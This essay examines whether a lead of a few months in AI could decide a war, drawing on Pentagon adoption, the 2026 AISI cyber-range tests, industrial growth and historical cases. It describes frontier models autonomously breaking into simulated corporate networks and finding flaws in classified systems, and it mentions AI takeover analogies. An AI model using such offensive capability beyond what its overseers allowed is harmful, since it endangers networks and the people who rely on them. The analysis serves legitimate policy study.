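Soldiers also have to trust an update before they use it. During fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship postponed installing AI-based software because of uncertainty about using it in combat. This seems sensible, since the crew might have died if the software failed. Other captains would be more willing to install software with a record of success, but building that record takes time.

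The Cipher Brief argues, contrary to Anthropic, that armed forces need "not months but years" to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. That claim is also too general, given what happened with Maven. An army that has already done the slow work of connecting its data and training its staff might exploit a better model within weeks. A lead of months would then be worth more to the side that had prepared for it, which might not be the side with the better model.

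### What the Pentagon has managed

The Pentagon tried to field weapons faster in 2023 with Replicator, a programme to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By its deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each and had already performed poorly in Ukraine.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. The programme had no budget line, so its staff had to use the armed services' existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and two offices then managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for its munition. Units also received the drones without new guidance on how to use them. Somebody with enough authority could have merged the two offices quickly, but better AI could not have.

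In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy meant to make the Pentagon an "AI-first" force. It treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than moving imperfectly, and it merged overlapping innovation offices. The Cipher Brief complained in the spring that the budget did not reflect the strategy. By August, Steckler still described most military AI as narrow tools that help people process information. He also reported that a Ukrainian company working with a British partner came first in the initial phase of a drone competition with more than $1 billion in contracts at stake, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up.

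Large organisations rarely change within a few months, so it is too early to call the strategy a failure. The same slowness would make a lead of a few months difficult to exploit. Steckler points out that the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test.

Several scholars have developed general theories about such delays. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues that the speed at which a country adopts a military technology depends on both money and how much its organisations must change. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading a technology widely matters more than inventing it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", expect its effects to unfold over decades because people and institutions adapt slowly. Richard Danzig, the former Navy Secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends less on the technology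 than on "the assimilation process".

These arguments rest mostly on technologies that could not help with their own adoption. An AI as capable as Aschenbrenner imagines could write the training manuals, connect the old databases and answer officers' questions at any hour. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that such systems would spread more like skilled workers joining a workforce than like cars or trains. This is a good reason to doubt that adoption would take decades, but a weaker reason to expect it within six months, because AI systems, like skilled new staff, can't approve their own weapons or put themselves in command.

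### Does a company's lead belong to its government?

The Pentagon and one of America's leading AI companies spent much of 2026 fighting each other in court, yet the argument about a decisive lead usually assumes that America acts as a single player.

Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks, under a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries.

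The courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon, by two votes to one, under a separate rule it had also relied on. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their defence work.

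Anthropic's model led the Artificial Analysis index in late November, but the Pentagon had been removing the company's models from its systems. In a war, the lead that matters is that of the best model the armed forces can use. Removing Anthropic's models probably reduced that lead only modestly, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which were also ahead of China, signed Pentagon contracts without the restrictions Anthropic wanted. The reduction would be much larger if only one company had an automated researcher and refused to let it design weapons.

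A determined government could probably force an AI company to cooperate eventually. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that, days before declaring Anthropic a risk, Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply its technology. But the dispute had lasted about seven months by the September ruling, longer than a six-month lead. In an emergency, the courts and the company might act faster, and an administration might not wait for them.

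The Cipher Brief claims that China could put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow". Beijing does have more power over its companies than Washington does, but that doesn't mean Chinese officers would trust the models or their units would know how to use them. The article gives little evidence on either point.

*Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, addresses the wider problem of turning AI into power. It offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose influence as AGI develops. Allowing for losses seems right, because a country could build the best models and still lose influence if its government quarrelled with their developers.

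### Would robots build the weapons?

The most ambitious reply to these delays is that AI would automate the factories too. Binder uses official tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Today, the supply of workers limits how many more factories are worth building. If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, the economy could reinvest most of its output. Binder finds that physical production could then double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. He assumes no new technology, so growth could be faster.

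If both countries' output doubles every d years, a head start of L years gives the leader 2^(L/d) times the output of an otherwise equal follower. With yearly doubling, a two-year head start yields four times the output, as Binder says. This would be an enormous advantage in a long war. A six-month head start yields only 1.4 times the output, and a two-month one 1.1 times. Neither would normally decide a war between large powers.

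The explosion also starts slowly. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double the first time, because the economy begins with few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots soared at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Makers of precision gears could currently supply enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if they sold to nobody else. The 2030 forecasts leave out robots that build robots, which would help little until there were many of them.

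AI could raise production sooner by directing human workers, for example by talking an inexperienced welder through each step. That might help convert a car plant or staff a night shift, but it wouldn't supply missing gears or a new power station.

An industrial contest would also depend on how much capacity each country started with. Suppose China started with twice America's capacity in the relevant industries and both countries doubled their output every year. America would need a one-year head start to match China's output. With a six-month head start, it would produce about 70 percent as much as China.

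## Could a lead be decisive before new weapons are mass-produced?

If testing, factories and training take a year or more, a country that is six months ahead has to win with whatever it can use almost immediately. Aschenbrenner suggests three possibilities if the intelligence explosion is rapid: hacking that shuts down the rival's armed forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, officials and their families with instant death, and advanced biological weapons.

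The last two require a lot of work outside a data centre. An attacker would have to build the drones, get them close to their targets unnoticed, and know where thousands of people were on the same day. Even if the attack succeeded, the rival's armed forces would still have their weapons, and possibly orders to retaliate. A biological weapon would need laboratory work, production and a means of delivery, and the attacker would have to protect its own population. Disease would also act too slowly to stop a nuclear power from striking back. Neither threat would quickly disarm a rival, so the claim about months depends mainly on hacking, which an AI can do largely from within a data centre.

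### What the 2026 tests found

AISI, the British institute, measures hacking ability partly on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to take over without human help. One range, on which it later tested Chinese models, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed on another range that includes industrial control equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers there, so the failure reveals little about its ability to attack machinery. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both ranges a few weeks later.

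Both networks were easy targets. Their builders had put in a sequence of weaknesses for the model to find, nobody was defending the networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks and automated malware protection. The model's task was to gain administrative control of the research network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that nobody had planted a route to that goal. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Britain's National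 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and could not find a complete route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-step company network | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | |
| 32-step company network | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | |
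| Industrial control | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed this test, in July, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which always succeeded, about two months later in September. This is good evidence that a short lead can sometimes matter a great deal. But counting only complete attacks may exaggerate the jump, because a model that completes most of an attack scores the same as one that makes no progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a smaller change between the same two models on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones, and neither model solved any challenges in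 the top category, "elite".

AISI's longer-running measurements also suggest steady growth more than a single leap. In February it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the models of a country six months ahead could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rival's models could. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by so much that they reached the limit of what the tasks could measure, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

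Zero Energy also had several features that made the attack easier, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI's safeguards were off, an important Windows protection was disabled because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal servers from the start, although they had no passwords. Most importantly for a military comparison, no security team, human or AI, was present to notice and remove the intruder.

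Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His caution and his concern both seem reasonable. An ordinary company may well be easier to attack than Zero Energy, but an armed force's most important networks should have people watching them.

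### What "Critical" means, and what the NSA has tried

OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber in September 2026, the first time it had given a model that rating. Under the 2025 version of its safety framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy later provided some independent support for the second criterion, since the Astra models received an objective and worked out the rest. But OpenAI's threshold concerns attacks on individual targets, so a model could meet it and still be unable to disable a country's armed forces all at once.

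American intelligence agencies have tested Claude Mythos on targets that resemble military ones much more closely. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, quotes Senator Mark Warner's claim that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. Warner attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA). However, an unnamed official told Finley that Mythos identified some vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time.

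The difference matters because finding flaws is only the first step in an attack. Even if Warner is right, the result depends on how much access the testers gave Mythos at the start. An agency can place a model inside its own systems to test them, but a foreign attacker has to get in first.

The NSA also seems to want the model for offensive use. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* cites a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt Mythos and support its use. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which draws on the New York Times, says that in August tests were still under way on whether Mythos could hack highly protected foreign networks. If that report is accurate, even the NSA, the agency best placed to know, did not yet know whether Mythos could do this.

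### From finding a flaw to disabling an army

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist, thinks hacking is the most plausible area in which AGI might greatly outperform people. But in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he argues that being better at cyberwar than anyone else falls far short of leaving an enemy defenceless. He points out that countries have already protected critical systems against human hackers, and that an AI has no reliable way around an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks.

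Stuxnet shows that attackers can sometimes cross an air gap, though it can take a lot of work. Most experts believe America and Israel built this malicious program to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control computers were not connected to the internet, so somebody had to carry the program in, perhaps without knowing it. The security company Symantec traced its development back to 2005 and found a version in circulation by 2007. Its best-known damage came in 2009 and 2010, when it appears to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. Iran replaced them within months.

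The attackers behind Stuxnet wanted the damage to look like ordinary breakdowns, and they might have done more if they had not cared about being caught. Stuxnet still gives some reason to doubt that a similar attack could succeed within months, because its designers needed detailed knowledge of one plant's equipment and reportedly practised on centrifuges of the same type. An AI could have written the code much faster, but it would still have needed the information, the test equipment and a way into the building.

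Russia's campaign against Ukraine included faster and more disruptive attacks. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers after spending more than six months inside the power companies' networks. Engineers restored power within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. About an hour before the full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russia attacked a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used and disabled tens of thousands of modems. Ukraine switched to other means of communication and was receiving Starlink terminals within days. In December 2023, hackers knocked out Kyivstar, a mobile operator with about 24 million customers. Ukraine's security service later said the hackers had been in Kyivstar's systems since at least May and had probably gained full access in November.

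| Attack | Known preparation | Immediate effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | At least two years | About 1,000 centrifuges destroyed | Months |
| Ukrainian electricity, 2015 | More than six months | 225,000 customers without power | Hours |
| Satellite modems, 2022 | Unknown | Tens of thousands of modems disabled | Substitutes within days, replacement modems over weeks |
| Kyivstar, 2023 | About six months to full access | 24 million customers affected | Days |

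Weisiger observes that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal, yet never disabled Ukrainian society in the way people had once feared. This is stronger evidence than Stuxnet because Russia was fighting a major war and had practised on Ukrainian systems for years. But it is evidence about human hackers, and Russia could not assign a skilled one to every Ukrainian network at once. A country with thousands of copies of a good model could. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 attacks like the one on Zero Energy.

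Running attacks in parallel helps most against familiar systems connected to a network. Zero Energy used Windows, which a model can learn a great deal about from public documents. Less is public about the software in a Chinese air-defence radar, so to attack it with confidence, the leader might first have to steal its documentation or obtain a similar radar for practice. A sufficiently capable AI could speed up the theft and would need less practice, but nobody has shown that it could do without either.

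Access gained in advance can remove some of these delays. Chinese hackers have already penetrated American communications and infrastructure in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns, and the NSA presumably has access to Chinese networks. A country that has spent ten years getting into its rival's networks could give a new model much better starting points. That makes a decisive lead of months more plausible, but it would be misleading to credit the resulting advantage to a few months' lead in AI.

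An attacker also needs many separate operations to work on the same day. Suppose that shutting down an armed force requires disabling 20 independent systems and that each attack has a 90 percent chance of success. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If each attack has a 95 percent chance, the chance that all 20 succeed is still only about 36 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, but that doesn't establish that it is reliable enough, because a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would do the same about one time in twenty. Systems that share software may fail together, which would help the attacker, and the attacker might not need to disable all 20. But the attacker can't rehearse the whole operation on the enemy's real systems without risking discovery.

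A partial success could still be valuable. If a cyberattack blinded an army for six hours, missiles and aircraft could strike during those hours. Russia tried this with the satellite network in 2022 and did not win quickly, although a stronger attacker might have exploited the disruption better. But such an attacker would be winning the war with its existing weapons, using an opening created by AI. If the rival had nuclear weapons, the attack would also have to disrupt its nuclear command systems.

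### Does a short lead favour attack or defence?

An attacker can exploit a flaw only until the defender repairs it. The same models can help attackers exploit flaws and defenders repair them, and some of the best results so far are defensive. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security* reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, after finding 22 in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The increase fits the surge in Firefox repairs that Anthropic reported. Bobby Holley, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

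Browsers are unusually easy to defend because a developer such as Mozilla controls the code and can send repairs to users quickly. The owner of a power station may have to wait for a supplier to write an update, then for a safe moment to install it. Browsers are not the only systems to benefit, however. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British pilot schemes used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. The NCSC now advises organisations to repair exposed systems within hours, and to replace or disconnect old ones that they cannot repair, but many will struggle to do either.

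Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'* that AI might reveal vulnerabilities faster than organisations could deal with them. He expected a "painful correction", after which defenders would be in a much better position. If he is right, the danger comes before defenders reach that position, and a lead of months could fall entirely within that period.

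The leader could repair its own systems first while finding flaws that its rival could not. Suppose the rival builds an equally capable model after six months and takes another two to repair its most important systems. The leader then has eight months to prepare and carry out an attack. If preparation takes six months, as it seems to have done at Kyivstar, only two months remain for the attack itself, but if AI reduces preparation to one month, seven remain.

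This is an advantage for attack, but the rival can start defending itself before it has an equal model. When AISI searched its own cloud systems for weaknesses, every model it tried found something worth fixing. A country with models a few months old could therefore remove many of the easier flaws. It could also disconnect equipment, keep manual controls and prepare spare communications, none of which requires better AI. China would have had plenty of warning. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese security analyst wrote that the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

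The leader also has to choose between repairing flaws and saving them for an attack. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, Chinese users can install the same update. If America kept a flaw secret to use against China, American users would stay exposed too, and Chinese hackers or their models might find it. This conflict is less serious for software that only one side uses, including the software in much military equipment, but the leader is also less likely to know its rival's software well.

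Current evidence suggests that a lead of months favours a well-prepared attacker in individual operations, especially one that already has access to its rival's networks. Such an attacker could steal secrets, interrupt services and perhaps disable some weapons. Keeping an entire military out of action long enough to win a war would take much more than the 2026 tests have demonstrated. Aschenbrenner is talking about systems far more capable than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the tests can't show that he is wrong. They do suggest that hacking skill is becoming easier to obtain more quickly than network access or certainty that an attack will work.

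### Could better strategy be enough?

Military advice doesn't require manufacturing anything. A superintelligent adviser might notice that a rival's supply system depends on one badly protected port, or predict how the rival's commanders would respond to a feint. It could examine far more plans than a human staff and revise them as reports came in. Poor decisions have often determined the outcome of wars, so a country with existing forces and a much better strategist might achieve a good deal within months.

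Games provide some evidence for this. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professional players over 10,000 hands of poker, a game of bluffing and hidden cards. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero, which negotiated with people in the board game Diplomacy, finished in the top 10 percent of players who had played more than one game in an online league. AI can therefore plan under uncertainty and deal with other people, at least to some extent. But both games have fixed rules and are easy to practise, unlike a war between America and China.

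Weisiger's main objection is that opponents in competitive situations learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence will lose some of the time. Pluribus lost many poker hands even though it came out ahead over thousands, and a government planning a disarming attack gets only one attempt. Weisiger's example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The German plan was brilliant, but if the French and British commanders had recognised it sooner and moved forces towards the Ardennes, they could have cut off the advancing army. An AGI might have identified the same plan as the best available, but the plan could still have failed.

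He adds that a newly deployed military AGI could have blind spots, which a determined enemy would look for. In Go, researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, and the opponent beat it in more than 97 percent of their games. A strong amateur then learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. More capable systems may have fewer such weaknesses, but a country only months ahead would have little time to find those in its own system before relying on it to win a war.

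Weisiger may underestimate how much a better AI strategist could gain without fighting a decisive battle. It could recommend dozens of modest moves, each with good odds, and abandon those that failed. Over several years, that might shift the balance of power considerably. Within six months it would have fewer chances, and the rival would have an AI adviser too, perhaps about as good as the leader's was six months earlier.

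## How large an edge has been decisive, and would it disarm a nuclear power?

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence that a technological edge can decide a war is the Gulf War. Most of his figures for it are roughly right, but the war supports his argument less than he thinks, because the Iraqis made mistakes that a better army would have avoided.

### The Gulf War

Situational Awareness gives 292 Coalition deaths and tank losses of over 3,000 for Iraq and 31 for the Coalition. The military analyst Stephen Biddle, in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), counts 240 Coalition deaths, and his figures are consistent with Iraq losing over 3,000 tanks. The air campaign destroyed about 48 percent of Iraq's tanks in the theatre and left about 2,000, which implies it destroyed about 1,850. One American corps then destroyed as many as 1,350 more on the ground.

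Biddle finds that the Coalition sent 795,000 troops and clearly outnumbered the Iraqis, although several of the main battles were fairly even. Aschenbrenner is wrong that it barely matched them in number, if that.

The edge of 20 to 30 years is harder to check, because it depends on which weapons you compare. Iraq's best tank, the Soviet T-72, entered service about a dozen years before the American M1A1, in the early 1970s rather than the mid-1980s. But Iraq also had much older tanks, and nothing like America's stealth aircraft. A smaller edge would help Aschenbrenner's argument, since with a tenfold speed-up, a lead of little more than a year would reproduce it. That assumes, however, that technology won the war by itself.

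Biddle argues that better technology alone doesn't explain why the Coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000 in the 1991 Gulf War, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. American Marines attacked in tanks from the 1960s, without the M1A1's thermal sights or armour, and still lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s fought hundreds of mock battles against skilled opponents with simulated T-72s and almost always lost.

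His explanation is that advanced weapons made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging. The best evidence comes from the Battle of 73 Easting, where three American cavalry troops attacked a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard in a sandstorm. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The Americans could aim at the piles, which did almost nothing to stop a shell. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force, so many crews mistook the first explosions for an air raid and ran to their shelters. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to enemy fire.

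Researchers later simulated the battle on a computer, changing one or two things at a time. In most runs they either corrected the Iraqi errors or removed American equipment.

| Change from the real battle | American vehicles lost in the simulation |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and receive a warning | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis receive a warning but don't dig in | About 2 |
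| As above, and Americans have no thermal sights | 39 |
| Americans have no thermal sights; Iraqis make both errors | 16 |
| Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air; Iraqis make both errors | 40 |
| Americans arrive strung out; Iraqis make both errors | More than 25 |

With both errors corrected, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles despite having all their technology.

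The table also gives Aschenbrenner some support. Correcting only one error hardly helped the Iraqis, and Biddle concludes that the more advanced the attacker's weapons are, the closer to perfect the defence has to be. With a large enough edge, perhaps no real army would be good enough. However, a rival six months behind in AI would have a capable AI adviser of its own, and it wouldn't need the world's best model to tell soldiers to dig their tanks in or to treat an outpost's silence as a warning.

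Biddle's argument drew several replies, which he answered in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). Thomas Keaney put more weight on air power. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts thought the Coalition's better awareness of the situation explained the result. Daryl Press argued that either technology or skill alone would have been enough. He pointed to Burqan, where lightly equipped Marines repelled an Iraqi attack without loss, and to Wadi Al Batin, where he thought the M1's armour made it almost invulnerable.

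Biddle answered that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi Al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi T-72s scored between 4 and 11 hits at very short range, which points more to poor gunnery than to perfect armour. The Iraqis still knocked out four M1s.

Biddle also complained that Press was answering an easier question, because Press wanted to explain a rout and Biddle an almost bloodless one. If "decisive" just means winning, Press may be right that the Coalition's technology was enough. But Aschenbrenner says that a leader in superintelligence could destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties". Biddle's study is about that kind of victory, and it gives good reason to think that such victories require an unskilled opponent as well as good weapons.

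Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, argued that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory and gave more credit to the training and equipment of American and British ground troops. In its official history, the Department of Defense also credited more than technology, calling the war a triumph of strategy, international cooperation, technology and people.

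It also dates the victory to seven months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The Coalition spent most of that time moving existing troops and weapons into position, and Iraq let it. A country with a six-month lead in AI could use up the whole lead on a deployment like that. Even this victory left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years.

### Iran's missiles

Aschenbrenner's more recent example is Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel, which he describes as 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies intercepted "99%". Iran launched more than 300 weapons, but over half were slow drones and only about 120 were ballistic missiles. Israel also had plenty of warning and help from American, British, French and Jordanian forces.

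Later attacks went less well for the defence. In October 2024 Iran fired roughly 200 ballistic missiles, and satellite images showed about 30 impacts at a single Israeli air base. In twelve days of fighting in June 2025, it fired about 550. By Israeli accounts the defences stopped 85 to 90 percent of the missiles they tried to intercept, but dozens got through and killed around 30 people.

The defenders also used up interceptors much faster than factories could replace them. America reportedly fired between 100 and 150 of its THAAD interceptors in those twelve days, perhaps a quarter of its stock and several years' worth of purchases at the rate it was then buying them. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, but that would take years of industrial growth, too long to help a country whose lead lasts months.

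Even the April 2024 result would not be good enough against nuclear weapons. If a defence stops each missile with 99 percent probability, and failures are independent, the chance that it stops all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

America's attacks on Iran in 2026, which in Steckler's view brought no strategic success, also suggest that a large edge may achieve little politically.

### Leads of three and four years

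If AI speeds up weapons research tenfold, a six-month lead amounts to five years of technological progress, so the Gulf War is the wrong comparison. Two famous historical leads were about five years, and neither forced a rival to submit.

Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906. It had ten heavy guns where most battleships had four, and its turbines made it faster than any of them. Germany's first comparable ship entered service in October 1909, almost three years after Dreadnought. But Britain didn't have a second such ship in service until early 1909, and one ship could not defeat a navy. Dreadnought also made Britain's many older battleships less valuable, which partly erased Britain's existing lead and let Germany compete. Britain stayed ahead by building more ships, and when the two fleets met at Jutland in 1916, the battle was indecisive.

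The American nuclear monopoly is harder for sceptics to explain because the weapon was so much more powerful, but it didn't make Stalin obedient. America tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. In those four years Stalin tightened his control of eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for eleven months, though the monopoly may have discouraged him from doing worse.

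By one official count, America had only 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Each took a large team many hours to assemble, and slow propeller-driven bombers would have had to carry them deep into Soviet territory. In May 1949 an American military committee studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities with atomic weapons. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile, the Red Army could have invaded western Europe.

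American leaders also didn't want to start such a war, so the nuclear monopoly doesn't show what a more ruthless government could have done. Once a country has trained a powerful AI, it can run thousands of copies straight away, whereas America needed years to turn one successful test into a large arsenal. The monopoly is therefore a poor comparison for a lead that works through hacking, but a much better one for a lead that works through new weapons.

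Counting years of progress can also mislead, because some years matter much more than others. Few four-year periods have changed warfare as much as 1941 to 1945, when physicists and engineers turned the atomic bomb from a theoretical possibility into a weapon that could destroy a city. Five years of progress made in six months might produce nothing as important, or it might produce something more destructive. A proponent of the argument can reasonably hope for a breakthrough, but has to explain why it would come during the lead and why the leader could use it at once.

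### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests come closest to what people fear from superintelligence, because tiny forces brought down empires of millions. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in August 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor.

The Spaniards who conquered the Aztecs and Incas had steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships. Their opponents had no iron, so the Spaniards were thousands of years ahead in metalworking. Yet this edge wasn't enough by itself. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then killed a large part of the city's population, including the new emperor, and Cortés took the city the following year with the help of many thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were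 finishing a civil war, which had probably begun because an epidemic killed the previous emperor. Even so, one Inca state held out until 1572.

Kokotajlo, who has used Cortés and Pizarro as precedents for an AI takeover, would see their allies differently, because finding and recruiting an empire's enemies is a skill that a very capable AI might be good at. That seems right, since China, Russia and America all have neighbours who fear them. But the Aztecs and the Incas had never seen a horse, whereas a modern government knows what its rivals are capable of, and a country a few months behind in AI would understand quite well what it was facing.

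| Case | Length of the edge | How the leader used it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–21 | Thousands of years in metalworking | About 500 soldiers at first, then many thousands of allies; smallpox | Conquest in about two years |
| Peru, from 1532 | Thousands of years in metalworking | 168 men seized the emperor after a civil war | Quick collapse, then resistance until 1572 |
| HMS Dreadnought, 1906–09 | Almost three years | One battleship until 1909 | An arms race |
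| American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | Four years | About 50 bombs by 1948 | No Soviet submission |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Between ten and thirty years or more, depending on the weapon | Forces that already existed, after months of deployment | A rout, but the regime survived |
| Missile defence against Iran, 2024–25 | Hard to put in years | Interceptors bought in advance | Most missiles stopped; some got through, and stocks ran down |

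These are famous cases, not a random sample, and people remember the conquests partly because they were so unusual. Still, in these cases, every country with a lead of three or four years could make only a few of the new weapons before its rivals caught up.

### Countermeasures

Weisiger argues that military edges generally disappoint because whatever gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target. As drones became more important in Ukraine, both armies invested in jamming and simple nets. He thinks the same would happen to weapons designed by AGI. Modern firepower is so intense that no system would survive on the battlefield for long. A country using AGI would have to keep replacing its best equipment, and the speed of its factories would limit how much AGI could help.

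He also thinks defenders have an advantage that cleverness can't remove. Troops who spread out, hide and give up ground slowly are very hard to break through. An AGI might find the easiest way past them, but it would still be hard. Weisiger expects AI to make well-supplied defences even stronger, and he points out that armies will get many of the benefits of fast machines before anyone builds AGI.

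The obvious reply is that every edge in his examples was small. Russia and Ukraine use similar drones, and neither has a million brilliant engineers working day and night. If the leader could redesign its drones every week while its rival needed ten weeks to find a countermeasure, each countermeasure would arrive too late. Amodei goes further, saying that countermeasures "will only be possible with comparably powerful AI", so in his view the whole question depends on whether both sides have it.

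Amodei's main point is sound, though he overstates it, since nets and trenches don't need AI. Weisiger's evidence comes from wars between countries with roughly similar technology, or from campaigns against guerrillas, so we can't learn much from it about a gap of a century. But if the lead were only months, the rival would have comparably powerful, slightly older AI, and by Amodei's own reasoning it should be able to find countermeasures. His reply applies to a lead this short only if AI progresses so fast that six-month-old AI is no longer comparable.

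Weisiger adds that winning battles doesn't guarantee political control. America had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the governments it wanted. He suggests that AI could make occupation harder, because people who suspect that every message is enemy propaganda may resist more stubbornly. This is a strong objection to Bostrom's idea of complete world domination, but it matters less if the country with the AI lead only wants to destroy its rival's armed forces, not occupy it.

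### Why some people doubt the nuclear deterrent

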